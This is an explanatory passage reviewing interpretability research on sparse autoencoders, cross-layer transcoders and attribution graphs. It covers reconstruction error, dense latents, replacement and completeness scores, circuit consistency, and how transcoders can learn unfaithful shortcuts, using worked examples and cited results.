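SAEs assume that only a few features are active at a time, so a signal that the model needs on nearly every token takes up scarce latents. If an SAE can have 60 latents active at once and ten of them represent such signals, only 50 are left for everything specific to the token. The SAE may then reconstruct activations better overall by leaving some of these signals in the error.

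SAEs do learn some latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens, which researchers call dense latents. It was unclear whether these reflected something in the model or were a by-product of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions occupied by an SAE's dense latents from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents as usual. This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model.

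Many of the dense latents came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line.

Sun and colleagues worked out what some dense latents do. In the early layers, some track the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph. Others are active on words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, rather than words like "the". In the last layer, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another group lies along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of these latents made the model more certain of its predictions. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers froze the model's rescaling step, so the model probably uses this direction to adjust its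 confidence.

Some dense latents in the middle layers are hard to label because their meaning seems to depend on the text. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers strengthened one latent of such a pair, the model's continuation moved towards whatever that latent had been tracking in that passage. A language model used as a judge could usually match a continuation to one of the two latents when given examples from the same passage. For the 11 pairs with the clearest effects, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases with examples from the same passage, compared with 53–80% with examples from other passages.

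Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of ordinary features. They studied dense signals that SAEs did learn. Their results make it plausible that the error contains more such signals, but they did not look for them there.

### Curved features

Each SAE latent stands for one direction, but some concepts may need more than one. Shi and colleagues review work in which Engels and others found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the activations of several models. In two of the models, copying only the activations in the circle's plane from one input to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. It is disputed whether such a circle shows that a concept needs more than one direction, since a similar circle can arise when a network compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features. Other researchers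 found that a model represents a count of characters along a curve, which an SAE splits into many separate pieces.

Curved features do not necessarily leave a permanent error. Suppose a feature takes values around a circle, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time for it. Seven evenly spaced latents leave about 6% of the feature's variance unexplained, and 36 leave about 0.3%. The error goes to zero as the number of latents increases. If two neighbouring latents can be active together, even a few latents can reconstruct the feature exactly. Because a circle lies in a flat plane, if an SAE missed it entirely, the circle's contribution to the error would probably be linearly predictable, like that of any other missing feature.

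So curvature often does more to make SAEs hard to interpret than to lower their scores. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of SAE on several curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAEs needed far more latents to cover each structure than it had dimensions. For the structure that represents years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. Someone reading these latents one by one could easily miss that they describe a single quantity.

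A feature that doesn't fit into any small set of directions would be more troublesome. Engels and colleagues mention a study by Csordás and colleagues (2024) that found such "onion-like" features in recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks. It's unclear whether large transformers have anything similar.

### The SAE's own mistakes

Part of the error has nothing to do with how the model represents concepts. The simplest example is shrinkage, which follows from the training objective given earlier. Suppose that only one feature is present, with strength s, and that the SAE has learned its direction (of length 1) exactly. Training then favours the latent strength f that minimizes

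(s − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = s − λ/2, so the copy is always too weak, even though the latent is right. Newer SAEs penalize the number of active latents instead of their strength, which reduces the problem. The copies that were 10% too short came from these newer SAEs.

Dead latents also add to the error, since they take up space in the SAE but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. In Templeton and colleagues' work, about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest, which had 34 million latents. Results for the largest SAE may therefore reflect what an SAE about a third of its size can achieve.

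The encoder can also activate the wrong latents. It sets all their strengths in a single step, whereas a slower method could search for the combination of latents that best fits each activation. Engels and colleagues tried such a search, called gradient pursuit, with the same learned directions and number of active latents. The search reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

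This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's mistakes, because a better choice of strengths should have reduced them. Engels and colleagues suggest that the search fixed only easy errors such as shrinkage. The learned directions may also be slightly wrong, which no choice of strengths can fully correct, or some of the nonlinear error may come from the model. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

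Information from earlier in the model predicted the error slightly better. SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 19 and on the outputs of attention and the MLP predicted between 6% and 10% of the error at layer 20. Neighbouring SAEs therefore capture a small part of what one SAE misses.

### Does the model use the error?

Both the linear and the nonlinear parts of the SAE's error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues tested this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B by adding each part back to the SAE's reconstruction separately and measuring how much the predictions improved. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

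In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether replacing a model's activations with an SAE's copy raised the loss more than adding a random vector of the same length as the SAE's error. It did, and he called the SAE's errors pathological. If he was right, SAEs were leaving out something especially important to the model's predictions.

Two later studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, found a less alarming explanation. According to Engels and colleagues, the effect disappeared when the comparison used a more realistic change, a step in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations. A likely reason is that a purely random vector mostly points in directions the model uses little, so it does unusually little damage for its length. SAE errors are then about as damaging as realistic changes of the same size, which suggests that they lie in directions that affect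 the model's output.

The damage is greater when researchers discard the errors at many layers. Marks and colleagues (2025) developed sparse feature circuits, which are diagrams of how a model does one task. Their nodes are the latents and errors of SAEs throughout the model. Shi and colleagues report that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any such circuit could perform. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Part of the disruption may come from distortions building up across layers, so the result doesn't show how much of the lost information was specific to the task.

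Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured these residual-stream errors using Google's public SAEs for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents, of which about 100 were active on an average token. On prompts from six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22.

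The low figure at layer 0 is not surprising, since an activation there encodes little more than the token itself. The high figure at layer 22 may be partly due to the prompts, because "Compute: 47 + 63 =" is not typical of the text on which such SAEs are trained. Even so, a researcher who studied how the model does these tasks using only the latents would have missed more than half of the variance at that layer.

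The same experiments show that the latents are necessary too. Li and Subramani recorded the error at each layer on the original run and held it fixed, so the model gave its usual answers until they switched off particular latents. Switching off the latents that addition problems had in common reduced accuracy on addition to zero, even though the errors kept their original values. On multiple-choice questions, the same procedure removed 55–72% of the model's accuracy. If the errors had contained a complete second copy of what the model needed, it should have kept answering correctly.

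In one task, the relevant latents differed from one sentence to the next. The model reads a sentence in which one of two named people gives something away, and has to complete it with the recipient's name. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the researchers switched off the 256 latents that at least half of the examples shared. But when they switched off the most important tenth of the latents for each sentence separately, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. The first result therefore doesn't show that the model was relying on the errors instead of the latents.

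## How much of a computation does a circuit diagram show?

Even a complete list of features would not show how the model gets from one feature to the next. Researchers try to show this for a single prompt with an attribution graph. In tests with cross-layer transcoders, features typically carry 60–80% of the influence that the graph traces from the prompt to the answer. The final diagram shows less than that, because researchers treat the model's attention patterns as fixed when they build the graph and discard most of the graph before they draw the diagram.

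### From the model to the diagram

Take the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a model should complete with "DAG". Before they can analyse this or any other prompt, Ameisen and colleagues have to train a cross-layer transcoder on the model. At each layer, an encoder turns the residual stream into a list of feature strengths, much as an SAE's encoder does. A feature at layer 3 can then write to the MLP output at layer 3 and at every later layer, in a different direction each time. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer n is the sum of everything that features write there:

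ŷₙ = W₁ₙa₁ + W₂ₙa₂ + … + Wₙₙaₙ

Here a₁ holds the feature strengths at layer 1, and W₁ₙ holds the directions in which those features write to layer n. Training minimizes the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

An SAE is less suitable for this job because it reconstructs an activation, which leaves the MLP's nonlinear step between one layer's features and the next. Transcoder features replace that step, so the effect of one feature on another is much easier to calculate, but they reproduce the MLP's output imperfectly. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. For the smaller 18-layer test model, the error was about 11.5%, with 10 million features and 88 active on an average token.

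Replacing every MLP with its transcoder at once produces a replacement model. In the test described earlier, the 18-layer model's replacement matched the original's top next-token prediction on 50% of the prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, and including them would probably have raised the figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. But that figure comes from sets of 50 prompts from the tasks being studied, where the next token may be much easier to predict, so the gap between 50% and 98.7% is weak evidence about which transcoder is better.

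The replacement model differs from the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its rescaling factors and the transcoder's error at every layer and position. They then hold these fixed. If an MLP adds 10 along some direction and the features account for only 8, an error node adds the missing 2.

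The local replacement model gives exactly the original model's output by construction. The outputs would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, because the error nodes would supply every MLP output. Building the model this way also creates two of the gaps described earlier: traces stop at error nodes, and the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did.

With the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions, and an edge in the graph is one such contribution:

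edge from s to t = (strength of s) × (fixed weight from s to t)

The fixed weight is the sum over every route from s to t that passes through the residual stream and the attention heads but not through another feature. If a "digital" feature has strength 3 and its weight to a "say D" feature is 0.5, the edge between them has a value of 1.5. The graph has such edges between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs.

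A circuit diagram leaves out any influence that works by changing the attention patterns. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which their graph can't show. Circuit diagrams also leave out inactive features by default.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers next prune the graph. They rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the top ones that together make up 80% of it. They then keep the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same two thresholds, after limiting the graph to the 7,500 most influential features.

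A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a person sorts the features into groups, called supernodes, and labels each one. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They go into one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. Grouping is necessary because the features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

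Grouping features into one box hides the differences between them. In the diagram for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The researchers also choose which groups to draw, and they tend to leave out necessary but dull ones, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. For this reason they deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams account for. The scores below therefore apply only to the larger graphs behind the diagrams, not to the diagrams that most readers see.

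### The replacement and completeness scores

Both scores compare the influence of error nodes with the influence of everything else. For each node, researchers take the absolute values of the incoming edges and rescale them to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the edges along it, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all the paths between them. If A is the table of rescaled edges and I is the identity matrix, the table of influences is

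B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Every path traced backwards from the output ends at a prompt token or an error node, because only these have no inputs. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from prompt tokens, so it counts only paths that run entirely through features. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

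Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 0.80, because the output and the feature each get 80% of their input from sources other than error nodes. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

Small losses compound quickly over longer paths. If 80% of the influence on every node comes through features, the share of five-step paths that run through features all the way is

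0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Two-thirds of the influence would then be lost to error nodes. For five-step paths to score 80%, features would have to account for about 96% of the input to every node.

This explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders, whose graphs have shorter paths. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer. The completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. If paths on the first prompt had similar lengths, compounding alone would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, which is close to the real values. (Shorter paths are only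 an improvement if the model takes equally few steps, which is a question for the next section.)

The telephone prompt is a single example. Over 260 prompts, switching from ordinary to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped a lot, though with diminishing returns.

Several groups have since reported scores for open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and tests it on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo and colleagues scored the Qwen3-8B-Base transcoder described earlier, which left 27% of the variance unexplained. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping step by testing features on related prompts and grouping those that respond alike. A blog post on the same method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*,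 gives scores for two graphs about capital cities, counting only the grouped features as explained.

| Graphs | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, one prompt, ordinary transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 18-layer model, one prompt, cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of 100 prompts | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
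| Two graphs about capitals, after automatic grouping | about 0.53 | about 0.83 |

Pruning lowers the scores, because the discarded nodes then count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues tried several thresholds on another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
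| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes is about as much as most people could take in at once, and at that size over 40% of the direct input to the important nodes is unexplained.

### What the scores leave out

A graph can have a high replacement score and still be hard to follow. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) points out that a graph made of all the model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph leaves nothing out, but it is no easier to read than the model.

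For the same reason, a transcoder can raise its score by using more features at once. Zhuo and colleagues compared four kinds of cross-layer transcoder. The one with the worst reconstruction left 32% of the variance unexplained but had the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this score to its larger number of active features, 452 per token compared with 360 or fewer for the others.

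The scores can also fall as the replacement model's predictions get closer to the original model's. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review of work on attribution graphs by researchers from five organizations, Shabalin, Piotrowski and three co-authors describe fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 to bring these predictions closer together. The gap between them, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

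Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found another mismatch when they built replacement models from a layer's most active neurons instead of transcoder features. At first, the neurons did worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and predictions, as Ameisen and colleagues had found earlier. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a simple linear correction for the neurons' output, the neurons matched the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but still left much more variance unexplained. Part of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to make little difference to the next-token prediction.

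They also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons, reading from and writing to almost the same directions. Across 13 public transcoders, such features made up around half of the active features in late layers. The remaining features depended much more on the random starting point of training. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and about 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. So two teams could train transcoders on the same model, draw graphs with similar scores for the same prompt, and still get many different nodes.

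Finally, neither score accounts for attention. A graph with a replacement score of 1.0 could still explain a multiple-choice answer only by showing which option the model attended to.

### Adding attention to the diagram

An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions. It converts the activation at the current position into a query vector and the activation at an earlier position into a key vector, then takes their dot product. Because each activation is roughly a sum of features, the score splits into terms, one for each pairing of a feature at the current position with a feature at the earlier one. In the earlier "Aunt Sally" example, the largest term would presumably pair a feature for "Aunt" at the last position with a feature at "Sally" that marks it as following "Aunt".

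*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between pairs of features and adds the results to attribution graphs. The number of pairs makes this difficult. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, so that no single head's pairs make sense on their own. The pairs explain only the attention scores, which the model then converts into shares that add up to 1, so the attention that "Sally" receives also depends on the scores of all the other words.

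Other researchers replace the attention heads with components that are easier to interpret. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, in which each feature has its own attention pattern, mixed from those of the original heads. The research group OpenMOSS trains sparse attention units to go alongside the MLP transcoders and calls the result a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, can draw graphs from these units and transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, and lists the feature pairs that made each unit attend where it did.

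These methods should make attribution graphs useful for many prompts on which they used to fail. However, attention units that imitate heads make errors, so adding them lets researchers measure a previously unmeasured gap but doesn't close it. The problem is also far from settled, since *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, still starts from the premise that researchers lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

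### How often the diagrams explain something

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. A trace can fail to explain a prompt even when features carry most of the traced influence, because a single error node can block the only path that matters, or a single unexplained attention pattern can hold the whole explanation. The published examples are successes, which the team describes as a biased sample.

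It can be hard to tell whether a failure is due to the tool or the model. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems, they found features for the final word of the second line, such as "rabbit", that were active before the model started that line. They took this as evidence of planning, and confirmed it by changing those features, which changed the ending. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the ending, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned word. The graphs can't distinguish between these explanations.

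Other groups have reproduced many of the original findings on open models, including Gemma-2-2B, Llama and Qwen3-4B. By the time of the 2025 review, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. In the review's section on these replications, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that the graphs are generally sensible, though some pieces are missing and some parts can't be interpreted. They find that the mechanisms are often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the models are smaller, and that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important steps.

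The review also points out that an attribution graph records what happened on only one prompt, a limit that would remain even without error nodes. A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To learn that, researchers have to compare many graphs and find what they share.

### Does the same circuit appear on the next prompt?

A single diagram reveals more about a task when the diagrams for different examples have more in common. Li and Subramani tested this with circuits, the small sets of model parts that matter most for an answer. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on the six tasks mentioned earlier.

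For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers used an automatic method to estimate how much each part of the model contributed to its answer, and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the parts and once with individual neurons. A model has a few hundred to about 1,200 heads and MLPs, and at least 229,000 neurons. They then set the parts of a task's circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 200 new examples.

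They checked whether circuits were consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if different examples of a task mostly use the same parts. It is specific if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

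Circuits of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. The model used much the same parts for addition as for science questions, so a diagram of those parts would reveal little about addition. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLPs. Circuits of neurons were specific to a task, but almost all of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in fewer than half of the other examples' circuits.

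Li and Subramani tested whether SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B combine the advantages of both, since features are meant to be better units than neurons. The latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. This evidence is preliminary, comes from one model, and concerns SAEs, not transcoders. It also doesn't necessarily mean that the method failed. The model may well use different features to add 57 and 39 than to add 23 and 14, because the digits differ, even if it follows the same general procedure. Grouping features by their role might reveal a consistent pattern where the individual features differ. Still, the result suggests that a graph for one prompt is a weak guide to which features will matter on the next.

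Circuits of this kind also reflect the attribution method at least as much as the task. Li and Subramani repeated all their experiments with a second automatic method, which confirmed the contrast between the two kinds of circuit but often picked different parts. Of all the heads and MLPs that either method selected for a task, only 23% appeared in both circuits. The circuits that the first method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

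### How much of the model does an answer need?

Any short diagram relies on the assumption that a small part of the model performs most of the computation on a given input. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Sparse or Dense?*, using 13 language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and 5,000 Wikipedia fragments of about 20 words each.

They treated each model as a network of connections. A connection carries what one attention head moves from one position to another, what an MLP adds at a position, or what the residual stream passes on unchanged. Starting from the output and working backwards, they kept every connection whose vector was larger than some threshold and set the rest to zero. They called what was left a trace, and made 15 traces of different sizes for each input. They then compared the next-token probabilities of the trace, Q, with those of the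 full model, P:

error = ½ Σ |P(token) − Q(token)|

The error is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. If the full model gives "Austin" 60% and the trace gives it 40%, with the missing 20 percentage points going to "Dallas", the error is 0.2.

In OLMo2-7B, an open model, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew, and the other models showed the same pattern. If a small circuit performed most of the computation, the error would have dropped sharply once the trace included it. A trace with about 30% of the connections was generally enough to reproduce the model's top choice, but the trace had to include most of the model to reproduce the full set of probabilities.

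Kervadec and colleagues summarize each input by its density, which is the area under the curve of error against trace size. If error fell in a straight line from 1 with no connections to 0 with all of them, the density would be 0.5, and most inputs were near that value. Some were much easier to compress, while others, with a density of around 0.8, needed nearly the whole model. The same inputs tended to be dense in different models, with an average correlation of 0.48, so the differences between inputs aren't just measurement noise.

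These results give an upper limit on how much of the model an answer needs, and the true amount could be much lower. The method selects connections by the size of the vector they carry, but a large vector can have little effect on the answer. A better search might therefore find smaller traces. Setting connections to zero can also push later activations outside their normal range, which would make the errors look worse. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Connections are also a coarse unit, because each one carries everything that a head or an MLP writes, even if only one of the many features in it matters. A computation could therefore involve most of the connections but only a small share of the features.

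Even so, the experiment suggests that the choice of what to explain affects how compact a computation looks. Most circuit diagrams explain one token, often the model's top choice, which was much easier to reproduce than the full set of probabilities. The kind of prompt also matters. Rare words needed denser computation than common ones, and in three of the five models tested for this, density fell as the model got more context. Computation also tended to be denser when the model was less certain, though the correlation was weak (0.06 to 0.28). Short factual prompts with a single obvious answer, which are popular in circuit research, may therefore make a model's computation look more compact than it usually is.

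## Can a summary match the model's output and still describe the wrong steps?

It can, because different algorithms can compute the same function. A tool is mechanistically faithful only if it also reproduces the layer's own steps.

Olah argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) that matching a model's output while describing the wrong steps became a much more serious problem when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and a clumsy description can still be true. A transcoder is also a hypothesis about how a layer turns its input into its output, and that hypothesis can be false even when all the transcoder's outputs match the layer's.

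### A layer that computes absolute values

Olah's example is a layer that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. Two neurons per number do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If x is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4.

Olah first trained a transcoder on inputs whose entries were either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1. It learned almost exactly these neurons. He then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that adds the following to the output:

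p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

This feature activates on p and outputs the answer for p. The real layer has nothing like it, since it processes p like any other input. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they stayed off when the input was p.

The sparsity penalty encourages the special feature, which handles p with one active feature instead of the usual three. Olah found that the amount of memorization depended on how often p was repeated multiplied by how strongly training favoured sparsity.

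The transcoder produces the right output for p but gets wrong which inputs each output depends on. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2, so the special feature has a strength of 3 − 2 = 1 on p. If x₁ drops from 1 to 0.9, the real layer's first three outputs change from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 1, 1). In the transcoder, the special feature weakens to 0.9 and the outputs become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph for p would therefore wrongly show the second output depending on the first input.

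Web text contains many repeated passages, so the conditions for this failure are realistic. But a language model probably memorizes some of those passages itself, and a transcoder feature for a passage the model memorized would be faithful. It is hard to tell from the transcoder alone whether the model memorized the passage too.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. He added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's:

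‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

This removed the memorized feature, but some of the others were still slightly wrong. In a large model, researchers could estimate the penalty with little computation by making small random changes to the input. Olah calls the work very preliminary. He also doubts that an exact match is desirable in a real model, because superposition probably adds many small entries to the Jacobian that no feature should reproduce.

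An ordinary transcoder imitates only one layer, which limits how far its steps can differ from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same data in memory after every step are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder's steps can differ more, because its early features can write directly to later layers.

### Skipping a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows what can happen with this freedom. The researchers built a two-layer model by hand, so they knew its steps. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the pairs:

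e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both pairs differ and 0 when only one does.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is yes and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. An attribution graph built from this transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the answer and omit the comparisons of a with b and c with d. In the real model, the answer depends on those comparisons, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks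 the model. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, found the correct two steps.

The sparsity penalty makes this shortcut cheap. In the common version, the penalty for an active feature is its strength multiplied by

√(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖² + ‖d₃‖² + …)

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the vectors it writes to each layer. A feature of strength 1 that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers costs 3, whereas nine separate features would cost 9. Some transcoders limit only the number of active features, and then writing to more layers costs nothing. Training therefore favours an early feature that can predict a later result over a later feature that computes it.

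However, lookup tables quickly become impractical as the number of inputs grows. Four binary inputs have 16 combinations, but 20 have more than a million. A transcoder for a language model can't store an answer for every possible text, so it may have to keep many of the model's real steps. The toy model shows that training can reward a transcoder for replacing those steps with a lookup table, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

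Preventing features from writing across layers would bring back the chains of repeated features seen in the Copenhagen example. But in a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that the model maintains across ten layers can look the same as a shortcut that skips nine of them.

### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody knows the true steps of a large language model, so the evidence for these models is indirect. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2. The cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also drew attribution graphs for several dozen prompts given to Gemma 2 2B. Nearly all the influence on the answer came from features in the first two layers when they used the cross-layer transcoder, but it built up roughly evenly through the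 model when they used ordinary transcoders.

This pattern fits the theory, but legitimate merging would produce some of it too. If a feature persists through many layers, a cross-layer transcoder should represent it where it first appears.

Two kinds of transcoder gave quite different explanations of the same prediction. Given the text of the MIT License, a standard software licence, up to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts the next word, "sell". The graph from ordinary transcoders contained features for words about selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs, which together produced "sell". This suggested that the model combines general knowledge of grammar with a little memorization. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb-list features and suggested that the model had simply memorized the text.

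A commenter online objected that this case shows only that the cross-layer transcoder missed a feature. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that this was the point, since the training objective rewards missing such features. The example alone can't establish that the objective was responsible, because the two tools came from different teams and other differences in training could explain the missing feature. It is also possible that the model did memorize the text and the ordinary transcoders were wrong.

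### Does faithfulness mean predicting unfamiliar inputs?

Another commenter wanted to see inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the toy model gave different answers, such as values other than +1 and −1. For this commenter, faithfulness was about whether an explanation still holds on inputs unlike the training data. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on such inputs, but thought faithfulness required more. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no input would distinguish them even though their steps differed. The commenter answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

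The toy model itself supports Lange's distinction. Consider the single-step formula

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

and add the three versions that swap a with b, c with d, or both. Their sum equals the two-step model's answer for every combination of inputs between −1 and 1, and not only for the 16 used in training. (This is a hand-made lookup table, and the trained transcoder's weights may behave differently.) No test within that range could distinguish the two, but an intervention could. Setting e, f, g and h to zero always changes a "yes" to a "no" in the two-step model, while the single-step formula has no such values to change.

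The right standard depends on what the explanation is for. The commenter's standard is enough for predicting outputs, but not for finding out whether a model calculated an answer or recalled it, or for changing one of the model's steps.

### Testing tools against known units

Hand-built models are much simpler than language models, so *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, designed so that its units would be easy to identify. Each of its five MLPs has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at once. Most of the neurons seem to have a clear meaning. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. When a language model used descriptions of the neurons to predict where they would be active, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary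 model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP, giving both the right number of latents and active latents. This MLP's output is a sum of eight known directions, so a perfect solution existed for both tools. The SAE's normalized error was 3.8% and the transcoder's was 1.0%, which would usually count as excellent. But when they matched each true direction with the most similar latent, the average cosine similarity was only 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. A perfect match would score 1, and 8,192 random directions in this space would score about 0.24.

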